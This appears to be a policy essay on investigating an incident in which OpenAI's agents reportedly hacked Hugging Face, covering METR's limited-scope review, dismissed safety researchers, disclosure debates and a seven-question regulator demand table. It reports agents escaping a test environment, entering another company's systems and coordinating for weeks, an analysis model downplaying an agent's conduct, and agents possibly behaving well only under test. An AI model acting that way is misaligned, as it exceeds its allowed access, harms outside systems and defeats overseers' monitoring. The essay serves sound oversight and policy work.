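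The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows the value and limits of outside investigation at a developer's invitation. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that three people spent six days at OpenAI and focused mostly on one week of activity. The scope excluded earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR took no payment and stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

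On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quoted further limits of the investigation from the full report. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers. They had too little time to read all the records, so they relied on other OpenAI models to analyse them, including one that had played a minor part in the incident. At least one of these analyses made an agent's conduct sound much more innocent than it was. One reader argued that nobody should call the work independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

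That criticism is fair about the arrangement but too harsh on the report. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited the investigators back twice when the data was inadequate, and METR told readers about the restrictions. The narrow scope was a greater weakness. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, other researchers later found public traces suggesting that OpenAI's agents had been coordinating for weeks, far longer than the period METR mainly examined.

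### The people who talk to evaluators

Evaluators inside a company still need employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, partly over a dispute about contact with outsiders. NPR reported that Korbak had been the technical contact for the two groups investigating the break-in.

OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a breach of trust and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni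 was working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the policies. The researchers may have broken a reasonable OpenAI rule, and they may have believed their jobs required what they did. Either way, the next employee who deals with an evaluator has a reason to say less. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

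Clear rules would reduce the risk for both sides. A company could list what its contact person may share without asking permission, keep a record of what they do share, and send disputes to someone outside the management chain. Legal protection is currently limited. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator like METR. A legislature could extend the protection to reports made to approved evaluators. A company that gives its staff a safe way to talk to evaluators should also have less reason to fear a leak like Facebook's.

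### What the public should see

People who want developers to explain more disagree about who should hear the explanation first. Those who put public disclosure first can cite the experience with platforms. Researchers caught errors in figures that Facebook and X had published, but the public still doesn't know what X told the Commission about its feed.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) argues for bodies that publish reasoned decisions about whether an AI company is keeping to its stated values, with fixed-term members and funding that the company can't withdraw. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. They report that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has wholly or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations, by the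 Board's own count. However, the decisions that bind Meta are about whether particular posts stay up. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a ruling on one refused request, which is much narrower than a ruling on whether to release a model.

Others would give regulators or auditors confidential access first. Brundage and colleagues argue that many important details should stay secret and that the public couldn't interpret them. After the Hugging Face break-in, two experts quoted by Common Dreams called for a federal body that could compel documents and testimony and work with groups like METR. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

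Developers worry about security and cost. Every outsider with access gives thieves another possible way in. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers routinely give software companies such time, and it is reasonable here too if it has a fixed limit. METR estimated that its six-day investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models at list prices. OpenAI paid and can afford it, but a small developer or a university could not easily do the same.

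These positions conflict less when different information goes to different audiences. Publishing incident counts is rarely dangerous, but publishing ways to bypass a safeguard often is.

### A demand after an agent leaves its test environment

If a developer admitted that one of its agents had left a test environment and entered another company's systems, a regulator with powers like the Commission's could send it these seven questions. They draw on the records Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping and on the questions METR thinks an investigation should answer.

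| Question | Record that would answer it | Independent check | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the agent do, and whose systems did it reach? | Complete activity logs with times | The affected companies' own logs | Regulator: everything. Affected companies: their part. Public: a dated summary |
| 2. When did the developer first have a warning, and whom did it tell? | Monitoring alerts, staff messages and notices to others | Staff interviews, and the dates on which outsiders complained | Regulator: everything. Public: the dates |
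| 3. Who approved the test, and which safeguards were switched on? | The approval, the risk assessment and the settings in use | An evaluator compares them with the published safety framework and tests the same safeguards | Regulator and evaluator: everything. Public: whether the developer followed its framework |
| 4. How often had its agents done something similar? | The incident register, and logs from training and earlier tests | An evaluator searches a random sample of logs | Regulator and evaluator: the logs. Public: the count and how the developer searched |
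| 5. What caused the behaviour? | The agent's written reasoning, training records and a log of recent changes | An evaluator reruns the situation, changing one condition at a time | Regulator and evaluator: everything. Public: the likely causes and how certain they are |
| 6. What has changed since, and does it work? | Test results from before and after the fix | An evaluator tries situations the developer hasn't seen | Regulator and evaluator: the method. Public: the failure rates |
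| 7. What did outside evaluators ask for and not get? | Their requests, with the developer's replies | The evaluators' own list | Everyone, unless a particular request would reveal a weakness |

Before sending the questions, the regulator should order the developer to preserve the logs and the model, as the Commission ordered X to preserve documents about its feed. Logs can disappear quickly. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. The order should also let an evaluator run the model in a sealed environment. METR couldn't rerun OpenAI's prototype because OpenAI had restricted access to it, though OpenAI may have had a good safety reason for doing so.

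The regulator could expect answers to the first three questions within days, since the records should already exist. METR accepts that a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months. Sometimes nobody will know the answer to question 5 yet. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause it. The regulator should accept such an answer if the developer shows which explanations it has tested. It shouldn't accept the agent's own account of its motives unless the reruns support it.

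The sample in question 4 matters because a developer can report only the incidents it noticed. Suppose it has logs of a million agent runs and reports five earlier incidents. If an evaluator draws 2,000 runs at random and finds four incidents, the full logs probably contain about 2,000. Reading even 2,000 long logs would take people a long time, so the evaluator will probably use a model to help. That model should come from a different developer, and people should check some of the logs it judged harmless.

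Question 6 also needs many runs. If the agent left its environment in 6 of 200 runs before the fix and in none of 200 afterwards, the fix has very probably helped. But the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 150 escapes a day for a developer that runs 10,000 similar tasks. The evaluator should also disguise the runs as ordinary work, in case the agent behaves well only because it recognises a test.

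Senator Blumenthal's letter to OpenAI also has seven questions and a 15-day deadline, though a letter from one senator doesn't oblige a company to answer. Two of his requests, for a list of all similar incidents and for any information OpenAI withheld from METR and Redwood, closely match questions 4 and 7. He also asks why OpenAI released Astra when it knew the model was harder to monitor, which the company could answer with general reassurance. A regulator would learn more by asking for the document in which OpenAI weighed that risk, with its date and the names of those who approved it.
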